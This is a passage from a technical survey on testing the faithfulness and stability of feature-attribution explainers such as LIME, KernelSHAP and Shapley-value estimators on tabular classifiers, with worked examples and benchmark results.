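But the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Classifier B, for example, uses only years employed, so a correct explanation ranks that feature first. ROAR removes it and trains a new classifier, which uses age instead and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they recommend testing several shares of features removed. With B, however, a wrong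 explanation that ranked age first would get the same score as the correct one at every share.

Retraining tests mostly measure what the data can predict. Frye and colleagues showed this by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features in survey data on drug use. Shapley values based on the accuracy of these forests agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single fixed forest. Hooker and Mentch compared shuffling with and without retraining on hourly bicycle rental data. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its column and kept the same forest, but as quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data, probably because other weather and calendar columns could replace it.

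ROAR also needs a large set of explanations, as Hase and colleagues point out, so it can't test the one given to a particular applicant. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an explanation with a better ROAR score isn't necessarily more informative. In their counterexample, the data consist of two independent coin flips, and the label is the first flip. One explainer identifies whichever flip the model uses. When that is the second flip, ROAR removes it but leaves the first in the data, so a retrained model can still predict the label from it. An explainer that always identifies the first flip gets a better ROAR score, even though its explanations don't depend on the model.

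## Checking the tests themselves

The coin-flip example exposes a flaw in ROAR because the correct explanation is known. Other faithfulness tests can be checked the same way. The tester applies each one to a classifier simple enough that the tester can calculate the correct attributions, then sees whether those attributions get the best score.

### Damaging a correct explanation

The score $f=0.1+0.4a+0.3b+0.1c$ has no interactions. For an applicant at $(1,1,1)$, with 0 as the replacement value, the slopes, removal effects and Shapley values are all (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so there is no need to choose between them. The table shows the results of three tests on this vector and on three damaged copies of it.

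| Attributions | Correlation with single-feature drops | Infidelity over all seven sets | Comprehensiveness, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Top two swapped: (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.79 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| One sign reversed: (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.4 |
| All multiplied by ten: (4, 3, 1) | 1.00 | 21 | 0.4 |

Infidelity detects all three kinds of damage. The correlation detects the swap but barely changes when a sign is wrong. Comprehensiveness detects only the swap, and at $k=2$ it would miss that too, because both lists would contain $a$ and $b$. Comprehensiveness alone would not be enough for a bank that tells applicants which features counted against them, because the bank needs a test that detects reversed signs.

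It is better still to increase the damage gradually and check that the score gets steadily worse. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) did this for a score that compares an explanation's features with a list of the correct ones. The damage consisted of missing features, extra features and wrong rankings, at levels from 0 to 100%, and the score fell steadily as the level rose. This confirms that the score responds to errors, provided the list of correct features is right.

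### Slopes or contributions

Benchmarks with known answers have to decide what counts as correct, and that decision can determine which explainer wins. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, trained logistic regressions on several public tables and treated the coefficients as the correct attributions. They explained 1,000 test rows from each table. These are some of the results for HELOC, a credit table with 23 features:

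| Explainer | Rank correlation with coefficients | Feature pairs in the right order | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 100% | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 92% | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 60% | 0.045 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 60% | 0.046 |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 50% | 0.039 |

Correct SHAP values could easily score only slightly better than random numbers, as SHAP does here, because in a linear model each value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Suppose debt has a coefficient of 2 and missed payments a coefficient of 1, both on standardised scales. An applicant with a debt of 0.1 and missed payments of 1.5 has SHAP values of 0.2 and 1.5 on the log-odds scale. The SHAP values therefore rank missed payments above debt, the reverse of the coefficients' order, though both rankings are correct.

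Exact SHAP values often rank a feature with a smaller coefficient above one with a larger coefficient. If two standardised features are independent and normally distributed, and one coefficient is $r$ times the other, the feature with the larger coefficient ranks first in a fraction $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r$ of rows. That fraction is 70% for $r=2$ and 61% for $r=1.4$, so SHAP's 60% on HELOC is not evidence of a mistake.

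PGI's apparent support for the ranking of explainers isn't independent evidence. PGI uses small noise, so it mostly tests slopes, which in a logistic regression are proportional to the coefficients. Both measures therefore favour explainers that report slopes.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle It*, objects that coefficients are the same for every row, which makes them a global explanation rather than a local one. He recommends the coefficient times the feature's value, $w_i x_i$, on the log-odds scale. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, ranks the features of a logistic regression in the same order as $w_i x_i$. Its rank correlation would be perfect with Akhavan Rahnama's answers but is 0.29 with OpenXAI's. On a stricter OpenXAI measure, the share of top features in exactly the right position,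 it scores 0.029, while random numbers score 0.046.

The objection is right about explainers that divide up a prediction, but coefficients are the right reference for explainers that report slopes, because a logistic regression has the same slopes for every row on the log-odds scale. Multiplying a coefficient by the feature's value also gives a result that depends on where the feature's scale starts. If age has a coefficient of −0.05 per year, a 42-year-old gets −2.1 for age. If the bank instead records age as years over 18 and adjusts the intercept, the classifier makes the same predictions, but the result for age becomes −1.2. The SHAP value relative to an average age of 42 is 0 in both cases.

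The fairest solution is to calculate the correct values separately for each quantity that explainers report. On a linear model, an explainer that reports slopes should match the coefficients, and SHAP should match each coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average in SHAP's background data. If SHAP doesn't match, that would point to a software error, too few samples or a mismatch in settings, such as the scale of the score.

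Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used a comparison that depends little on the choice of baseline. They simulated additive data, trained neural networks on it, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 rows, instead of comparing features within a row. Changing the baseline of a linear effect shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount, so it doesn't change the correlation. Shapley-based methods did well and gradients did badly, with correlations that varied widely around zero for continuous features. But in another simulation, where only 10 of 20 features mattered, gradients separated those 10 from the rest almost perfectly when the effects were linear. Correlating across rows also misses errors in the size of one feature's attributions relative to the others.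 An explainer could multiply one feature's attributions by ten, and so rank it first in most rows, without lowering the correlation.

Success on a linear model also proves little about other classifiers, as Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges. LIME fits a linear surrogate, so a linear classifier is its easiest case. A wide kernel can reverse the signs of LIME's attributions when the classifier's score is curved, but this never happens on a linear model.

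### Planted rules and trained classifiers

Synthetic data allow more complicated answers. The benchmark's designers write a rule that generates the labels, train a classifier on the data, and check whether the explanations name the features in the rule. But the classifier may have learned a different rule. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the labels depend on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. An accurate classifier might use C and D instead, and an explanation that correctly named them would lose points.

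Either the explainer or the classifier could cause a poor score, and Akhavan Rahnama calls this uncertainty the blame problem. It also affects perturbation tests, because a classifier's odd response to an altered row can make a correct explanation look wrong. According to Akhavan Rahnama, only answers taken directly from an interpretable model avoid the problem.

Koenen and Wright report that XAI-Bench, a synthetic benchmark from 2021, generates data from additive functions and uses Shapley values as the correct answers, which suits at least SHAP. Agarwal and colleagues cite research arguing that models trained on this data may not follow those answers. To try to prevent this, their own generator uses independent features and well-separated clusters of rows. Within each cluster, each feature has a 25% chance of being relevant. They prove that the most accurate possible model on such data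 follows the correct answers built into it.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that trained models are usually less accurate than the best possible model. The clusters cause another difficulty. By default, the generator centres the first clusters 6 standard deviations from zero, each along a different feature. A classifier needs that feature to determine which cluster's rule applies, but the planted answers usually list it as irrelevant. If SHAP replaces the feature's value with one from another cluster, the row lands near the origin, where there are no data, and the score may change a lot. SHAP would then correctly give the feature a large attribution, and the benchmark would count it as an error. Akhavan Rahnama found a similar conflict in a plot of a trained network, which used a feature to separate one cluster from its neighbour although the planted answers for that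 cluster excluded it.

Moustafa's benchmark has the same weakness in a stronger form. Its 11 synthetic datasets each have 10,000 rows and 48 features, and different groups of rows follow different rules. Moustafa trained a model, such as a random forest, on each of about 4,000 candidate datasets and picked 11 that ranged from the worst performance to the best. The overall score gives more weight to the harder datasets, where the model has probably learned the rules least well and the planted answers are therefore least likely to describe it. Moustafa compared LIME with Anchors, a method that explains predictions with rules, but published no figures for either.

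### Classifiers built by hand

Lee and colleagues avoid the blame problem by setting a neural network's weights by hand, so that it follows a known formula exactly. Each small network in XAI-Units tests one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. For most of them, the correct attribution is how much the output changes when a feature is set to 0. For a weighted sum, this is $w_i x_i$. KernelSHAP, which looked almost random in OpenXAI, makes no error on this network. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the networks.

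| Explainer | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

KernelSHAP and Shapley Value Sampling both estimate Shapley values, so with enough samples their errors should be about the same. On the conflict network, where some features cancel the effect of others, KernelSHAP's error is more than eight times that of Shapley Value Sampling, most likely because it sampled too few coalitions. The problem doesn't show up on the weighted sum, and a benchmark with only linear models would have missed it, because a regression can recover a linear formula exactly from a small sample.

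Even exact Shapley values would lose points on two of these networks, because when features interact, Lee and colleagues calculate the correct answers by adding the features in one fixed order. The yes/no feature joins before the continuous one in the interaction network and after it in the conflict network. If debt is the continuous feature and unsteady income the yes/no one in the earlier credit example, the first order gives (0.30, 0.50, 0.00) and the second gives (0.30, 0.20, 0.30). The exact Shapley values, (0.30, 0.35, 0.15), have a mean squared error of 0.015 against both. Even when a network is built by hand and its behavior is fully known, the test's designers still have to decide how to divide a joint effect.

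These networks are particularly useful for finding software errors. One of them has inputs that can't affect its predicted probabilities, so their attributions should be zero. DeepLIFT, an explainer for neural networks, had an error of 62.9 on it. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used library of explainers, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the raw outputs before them. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. They accept that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, and supply trained versions for comparison. But a trained version only approximates the formula, which brings back some of the blame problem.

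### Random attributions as a minimum standard

Nobody can calculate the correct attributions for most real classifiers in a way that every explainer would have to match. A weaker check is still possible: a faithfulness test should give better scores to real explanations than to random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call the underlying property diagnosticity. If $u$ is a more faithful explanation than $v$, the diagnosticity of a test $F$ is the probability that $F$ scores $u$ better:

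$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v).$$

To estimate it, they paired explanations from methods such as LIME with random numbers and counted how often each test scored the real explanation better. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier, with three text datasets and two classifiers. If the real explanation is actually better in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from sampling error.

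| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation | 73% | 75% |
| Correlation with single-word drops | 67% | 71% |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8% | 10% |

Even comprehensiveness, the best test here, failed to score the real explanation better in about a quarter of pairs. A single comparison of this kind is therefore weak evidence, although an average over many rows can still be informative. The 8% figure makes the last test look worse than it is, because Chan and colleagues' measure counts ties as failures. Ties are common in this test because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score 0.

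Ties matter even more in tables with few features. Suppose a correct explanation is compared with a random ranking on comprehensiveness at $k=1$, and every feature has a different effect. The random ranking has the same top feature with probability $1/d$, so the correct explanation wins 67% of the time with three features and 90% with ten. It never loses, but the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness still looks worse with three features than on text, so it makes sense to report wins, ties and losses separately.

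Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly because they need only five classifier queries per explanation, against an average of 87 for the correlation tests. That advantage disappears in a table with ten columns. Their results also come only from text, so anyone testing tabular explanations should measure diagnosticity again on their own classifier, which requires little more than a random number generator.

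Random attributions also serve as the null model in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026). Metamorphic testing checks software whose correct output is unknown by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The paper applies it to SHAP and LIME on two regression datasets, California house prices and wine quality. For each dataset, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb trained 85 models and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, 16 for houses and 27 for wine. The table shows how often the explanations violated each of five expectations over 50 test rows.

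| Expectation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
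| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the prediction in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

These percentages need to be compared with what chance would produce. Random attributions would violate the first expectation half the time, so 6% is very good and 26% is about halfway to chance. The third expectation requires two conditions to hold at once, so two independent coin flips would fail it 75% of the time. SHAP's rates of 66% and 76% are close to that, which suggests that when it named different top features for two models, the difference was weak evidence of how the models behaved. Spieker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own random baseline.

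A null model can also be too easy to beat. Random attributions violated the fourth expectation 100% of the time, against about 30% for SHAP and LIME. But this expectation also requires the explanation to stay almost the same when a row is altered, so random attributions fail automatically if the tester draws new numbers for each altered row. An explainer that returned the same arbitrary vector for every row would pass that part, although it would be useless. A random vector that stays fixed across the altered copies of a row would be a fairer baseline.

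An explainer can score well on an expectation just because the expectation rarely applies. LIME named the same top feature for all 27 wine models in almost every row, so it got a perfect score on the third expectation when Spieker and colleagues included pairs of models that agreed. They warn that LIME may be hiding real differences between the models.

The metamorphic tests fail the known-answer check for SHAP. They add the same amount to each standardised feature, so they measure slopes. In the linear example with coefficients of 2 and 1, exact SHAP values would violate the first expectation in 30% of rows. SHAP's higher violation rate on the last expectation for houses, 51% against 33% for LIME, may partly reflect this mismatch between slopes and SHAP values. Spieker and colleagues say that a violation calls for further analysis and doesn't necessarily mean the explainer has failed.

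### Tests that repeat the explainer's calculation

An explainer can get an excellent score because the test performs the same calculation as the explainer. The large tabular benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, from May 2026, contains an example. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 datasets, and explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation. Where possible, they chose five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and five that all three got wrong. They grouped the results by the models' F1 scores, in bands of five percentage points.

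Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and reports the change in the output. The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with changes of the same kind. If both use the same replacement values, the test correlates a list of numbers with itself, so the result is 1.00 for any classifier.

| Explainer | Faithfulness estimate, range of group averages |
|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 |
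| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 |

The best result for Feature Ablation within each group was between 0.96 and 1.00. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the explainer's similarity to the test raises the correlation. The averages are below 1.00, so the two calculations probably differed in some details, such as the replacement values.

Feature Ablation is still exactly right for a user who wants to know what happens when one feature's value changes to the average, but then the score adds no information. In the earlier credit example, the single-feature removal effects got a perfect score when the test removed one feature but scored far below the Shapley values when it removed two. Changing how many features the test removes, or the replacement values, is a quick way to find out whether an explainer scores higher because it uses the same calculation as the test.

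The low scores for the other two explainers, LIME and KernelSHAP, also need careful interpretation. Pereira and colleagues gave each only 200 samples per explanation, far below the defaults of the LIME and SHAP libraries. Their tables had 93 features on average, and one had 1,776, far too many for a regression on 200 samples to estimate well. LIME also used a narrow kernel, and Pereira and colleagues attribute its unstable results to such settings.

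Selectivity, the deletion test, is less circular because it depends only on the order of the features. But the averages for the three explainers differ by at most about 0.04 within a group, while the group averages run from 0.28 to 0.64, so the result depends far more on the datasets in the group than on the explainer. Pereira and colleagues consider selectivity useful for comparing Feature Ablation fairly with the other two. Because the benchmark has no random ranking, though, nobody can tell whether the three explainers are equally good or the test fails to separate good rankings from bad ones.

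Studies of tests can also be circular. To produce some of their "faithful" explanations, Chan and colleagues removed one word at a time and recorded the drop in probability, which is how comprehensiveness works for a single word. Some of the high diagnosticity of comprehensiveness may come from the pairs that contain these explanations.

Pereira and colleagues also measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. In the group with F1 scores of 90% to 95%, the average sensitivity for rows that all models classified correctly was 1.362 for KernelSHAP and 0.181 for LIME. They didn't rerun the explainers on unchanged rows, so KernelSHAP's figure may include noise from drawing new coalitions as well as a response to the changed input. Feature Ablation makes no random draws, so its 0.641 in the same group can't come from such noise.

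### What leaderboard averages conceal

A benchmark usually reports one average per explainer, which doesn't show how much the explanations vary. In one of Pereira and colleagues' groups, LIME's average faithfulness estimate was 0.18, but individual results ranged from −0.34 to 0.98. A few extreme values can also dominate the average. In another group, Feature Ablation's worst-case sensitivity averaged 12.8, and the largest value was 72.6.

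Standard errors don't solve this, because they describe how precisely an average is known, and an applicant who receives one explanation needs to know how bad a single one can be. Agarwal and colleagues report most of their averages with a standard error of 0.00, after rounding. With 1,000 rows, that is compatible with a standard deviation between rows of up to about 0.16.

The public leaderboards of OpenXAI show one average for each explainer, dataset and model, with no measure of spread. Their feature agreement score, the overlap between an explainer's top features and the correct ones, also seems to fall below 1 for a perfect explanation. On HELOC, which has 23 features, the gradient of a logistic regression has a perfect rank correlation with the coefficients but a feature agreement of only 0.957, or 22/23. On the synthetic data, which has 20 features, its feature agreement is 0.950,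 or 19/20. The calculation apparently gives a perfect explanation $(d-1)/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so an average over several datasets would partly reflect how many features they have.

The same HELOC leaderboard contains a more serious inconsistency. Two explainers both have a perfect rank correlation and the maximum feature agreement, so they rank the features identically and should have the same PGI. But their PGIs are 0.129 and 0.054. The leaderboard must therefore have ranked the features differently for PGI than for the agreement measures, perhaps by magnitude in one case and by signed value in the other.

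On HELOC, the gradient's sign agreement (the share of top features that also have the correct sign) is 1.000 in Agarwal and colleagues' paper but 0.469 on the leaderboard, about half the apparent maximum of 0.957. The explainer may have described whichever class the model predicted, while the coefficients always describe the same class. Every sign would then be right for about half the borrowers and wrong for the other half. But the average would also be 0.469 if every borrower's explanation had about half its signs wrong. Correcting the class would fix every explanation in the first case, but in the second the explainer would be useless for telling borrowers what counted against them.

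## Why the same explainer gives different answers

The classifier gives the same row the same score every time, but a new run of LIME or KernelSHAP usually draws a new sample of artificial rows, so the attributions change. LIME randomly draws rows around the instance, while KernelSHAP can randomly draw the coalitions, the background rows or both.

### New artificial rows in every LIME run

A default LIME attribution is roughly the difference between two averages, one over the quarter or so of the rows that share the instance's bin and one over the rest. With $n$ rows, its standard error is about

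$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{n\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac34}}\approx\frac{2.3\,s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the typical gap between the classifier's score and the surrogate's prediction. If $s$ is 0.2, the standard error is 0.0065 with 5,000 rows and 0.015 with 1,000. The noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

LIME's coefficients vary between runs because its linear surrogate doesn't fit the model's score exactly. If the score were exactly linear in LIME's binary features, every run would return the same coefficients, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. A surrogate with a low $R^2$ therefore tends to be less consistent as well as less accurate.

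A narrow kernel adds noise because it gives most rows almost no weight. The effective number of rows is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of row $i$. For a table with ten features and 5,000 artificial rows, typical values are:

| Kernel width | Effective rows |
|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 4,900 |
| 1 | 2,800 |
| 0.75 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 20 |

At a width of 0.5, about 20 rows' worth of data has to determine ten coefficients and an intercept.

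Feature selection can turn small differences between samples into different lists of features. Suppose an explainer selects five features, and two candidates for the last place would each get an attribution of about 0.05. A slight change in the sample determines which one is selected, and the other's attribution drops to 0. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, ran LIME 100 times on one row of a breast cancer table with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 artificial rows and selected five features, but only three features appeared in every run. LIME selected features with the lasso, a regression method that adds them one at a time, so a near-tie at any step can change the list.

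The amount of variation depends on the classifier and the instance. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of six rows of synthetic data, and the top three features varied between runs. They also explained a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features. They count sensitivity to settings as another source of uncertainty. However, changing the sampling width changes the value LIME is estimating, so drawing more rows would not remove that difference.

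### Coalitions and background rows in KernelSHAP

As *RelShap* (2026) describes, KernelSHAP enumerates every coalition of $d$ features if its budget exceeds $2^d-2$, which counts all but the empty and full coalitions. Eight features make 256 coalitions, so a budget of 1,024 covers them all and any remaining noise comes from the choice of background rows. Sixteen features make 65,536, so with the same budget KernelSHAP has to sample coalitions. Hwang and colleagues still found some disagreement between runs on the 16-feature German Credit data when they used the whole training set as background, which suggests that coalition sampling caused it.

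*Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, shows that if the features don't interact, KernelSHAP is exact once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine every coefficient. As with LIME, sampling makes the regression vary between runs only where a linear function doesn't fit.

The background noise has a simple formula. If KernelSHAP uses every coalition and explains the classifier's output directly, its attribution for feature $i$ is the average of $K$ separate attributions, one relative to each background row. If those have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, then for independently drawn rows

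$$\text{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt K}.$$

KernelSHAP already queries the classifier for all the scores this calculation needs, so a tester can estimate the standard error from a single run by keeping the scores for each background row separate. Drawing the rows without replacement from a table of $N$ rows multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1-K/N}$. The standard error falls to zero when the background is the whole table, which is practical for a few hundred rows. A background of all 36,000 training rows that Hwang and colleagues used from Give Me Some Credit would take 360 times as many queries as a background of 100 rows.

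### How often two features swap places

Suppose a classifier's score is $0.30x_1+0.28x_2$ and both features are 1 for the applicant. In the population that supplies the background rows, each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance. The attributions are

$$\phi_1=0.30\,(1-\bar z_1),\qquad \phi_2=0.28\,(1-\bar z_2),$$

where $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_2$ are the features' averages over the background rows. Both averages should be 0.5, so the target values are 0.15 and 0.14.

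With $K$ rows, each average has a variance of $0.25/K$. The gap between the attributions has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\,(0.30^2+0.28^2)}{K}}\approx\frac{0.205}{\sqrt K}.$$

With 100 rows, that is 0.0205, twice the gap. A run then puts the features in the wrong order with probability $p=0.31$, by the normal approximation. Two runs disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 43%.

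| Background rows | Standard error of $\phi_1$ | One run has the wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 31% | 43% |
| 400 | 0.0075 | 16% | 28% |
| 1,600 | 0.0038 | 3% | 5% |

The attributions are fairly accurate even with 100 rows. Their order is unreliable only because the target values are so close. If the second coefficient were 0.20 instead of 0.28, two runs with 100 rows would disagree on the order less than 1% of the time. Correlation between the features also matters, because if the two always had the same value in the background, their errors would move together and the order would never change.

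Sixteen times as many rows also means sixteen times as many queries. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain the predictions for 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions, or nearly ten seconds per borrower. At that rate, 1,600 rows would take about two and a half minutes per borrower.

### How many coalitions are enough

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee derive the noise that comes from sampling coalitions. For their unbiased variant with $n$ sampled coalitions, the covariance of the attributions is approximately

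$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar\phi_n)\approx\frac1n\,C\,\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(Z\,v(Z)\bigr)\,C^{\top},\qquad C=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}}{\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

Here $Z$ is a random coalition written as 1s and 0s, and $A=\mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}]$. The matrix $C$ depends only on the number of features, so the tester only has to estimate the covariance in the middle, using scores already computed during the run. Each variance is proportional to $1/n$, and each standard error to $1/\sqrt n$.

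Covert and Lee couldn't prove the same rule for the original KernelSHAP, but in their experiments its variance multiplied by $n$ stayed constant. They therefore suggest running several small estimates of $m$ coalitions each and scaling their covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac mn\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_m).$$

They stop sampling when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Suppose the attributions run from −0.1 to 0.3, so the target standard error is 0.004. If small runs of 256 coalitions have a standard error of 0.02, it has to fall by a factor of five, which takes 25 times as many coalitions, or 6,400. In their experiments, such forecasts of the number of coalitions needed were somewhat too high at first and improved as sampling continued.

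Meeting this criterion doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Two features with target values 0.01 apart and independent errors of 0.004 would still swap places in about 7% of pairs of runs. The calculation also treats the background as fixed, so its confidence intervals don't cover changes caused by drawing new background rows.

When the two sources are independent, their variances add. Suppose the background contributes a standard error of 0.015 and the coalitions 0.010, for a total of 0.018. Using four times as many coalitions lowers the total only to 0.016, while using four times as many background rows lowers it to 0.0125. Both options quadruple the number of queries, so it helps to find out which source is larger before adding samples.

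### Steadier versions of LIME

The method of Zhou, Hooker and Wang, which shares the name S-LIME with the local-sampling method of Gaudel and colleagues but works differently, increases the sample until the feature selection settles. At each step it takes the two features most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. If their correlations are $\hat c_1>\hat c_2$, it accepts the first only if

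$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the difference and $Z_\alpha$ is the normal cut-off for error rate $\alpha$. The factor of 2 is there because the question is whether a second, equally noisy run would agree. If the test fails with a p-value of $p$, the method draws a larger sample of

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

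rows. With 1,000 rows, an error rate of 5% and a p-value of 0.20, it would ask for about 3,800 rows. With a p-value of 0.40 it would ask for 42,000, which is why the method needs a cap. Two features with equal effects would always reach it.

On the breast cancer table, the average overlap between two runs' five-feature lists rose from 0.59 to 0.85, where 1 means identical lists. But the cap was 10,000 rows and ordinary LIME had only 1,000, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from using more data. On hospital records with 600 features, Zhou and colleagues raised the cap to 100,000. The test covers only which features enter the list, so it doesn't guarantee precise attributions.

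*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) addresses the narrow kernel instead. In LIME's default settings for images, a sample with one region missing gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, so the ridge penalty dominates. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so it draws nearby samples more often and gives every sample the same weight. In the earlier table with ten features and a width of 0.5, this would mean drawing each feature from the instance's own bin 71% of the time instead of 25%. All 5,000 rows would then count equally, whereas LIME's weights made them equivalent to about 20 rows.

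The version of GLIME that imitates LIME's kernel has the same target value as LIME, so it is more consistent without being less accurate. Other versions, which add normal or uniform noise around the instance, sample a different neighbourhood and so estimate a different quantity. Tan and colleagues tested images and text rather than tables. On images, LIME was still inconsistent with over 2,000 samples, while GLIME needed only 200 to 400. The gain for tables would be negligible at LIME's default kernel width, where 5,000 rows already have an effective sample size of about 4,900.

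BayLIME, from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, combines the sampled result with a prior estimate. For a single standardised feature and equal weights $w$, the attribution is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the ordinary regression estimate, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ express confidence in the prior and in the new data. If $\lambda/\alpha=200$, $w=1$ and $n=200$, each gets half the weight and the run-to-run variation halves. But if the prior is 0.05 and the target value 0.15, the runs now average 0.10.

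Zhao and colleagues reran the explainers 200 times on Boston house prices. Informative priors made the rankings more consistent, while uninformative priors left BayLIME indistinguishable from LIME. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". With no new samples, BayLIME would return the prior every time and be perfectly consistent without querying the classifier. For tabular data, they used the average explanation of similar instances as the prior. This is a questionable choice for a local explanation because it pulls an unusual applicant's attributions towards those of more typical applicants.

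### Steadier estimates of Shapley values

Covert and Lee's simplest improvement is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. The original KernelSHAP needed on average nine times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy. Pairing works because it cancels the noise from interactions between two features. In the earlier credit example, keeping only debt gives a score of 0.3, and keeping the other two features gives 0.4. The difference is exactly debt's Shapley value minus those of the other two features, $0.35-0.30-0.15=-0.1$. If a score has no interactions among three or more features, the difference within every pair equals the Shapley values of the coalition's features minus those of the rest, so the regression is exact once it has enough pairs.

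Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, reduce the randomness by changing the order in which KernelSHAP selects coalitions. They group coalitions into layers, where layer $i$ contains those with $i$ features present or $i$ features absent. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP fills the first two layers with 240 and draws the remaining 960 at random from the 32,526 in the other five. Their method also fills the third layer, which has 910 coalitions, and draws only the last 50 at random from the fourth. With 15 features, a budget of 30, 240 or 1,150 exactly fills the first one, two or three layers, which removes the coalition noise because none are drawn at random.

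The cheapest option uses only the first layer, which needs just two coalitions per feature. Each attribution is then the average of what the feature adds to the baseline and what its removal takes from the full row, plus the same correction for every feature so that the total is right. This is perfectly consistent but can be wrong. For the score $0.22x_1+0.6x_2x_3x_4$, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the results are:

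| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| First layer only | 0.145 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The top feature comes last in every run. Kelodjou and colleagues compared the first-layer values with exact ones on five tables and describe the rankings as almost the same. That description fits a random forest on Boston house prices, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 and an $R^2$ of 0.99. For a random forest on credit card defaults, the averages over only ten rows were 0.64 and 0.02, so the first-layer values predicted the sizes of the exact ones hardly better than giving every feature the same attribution.

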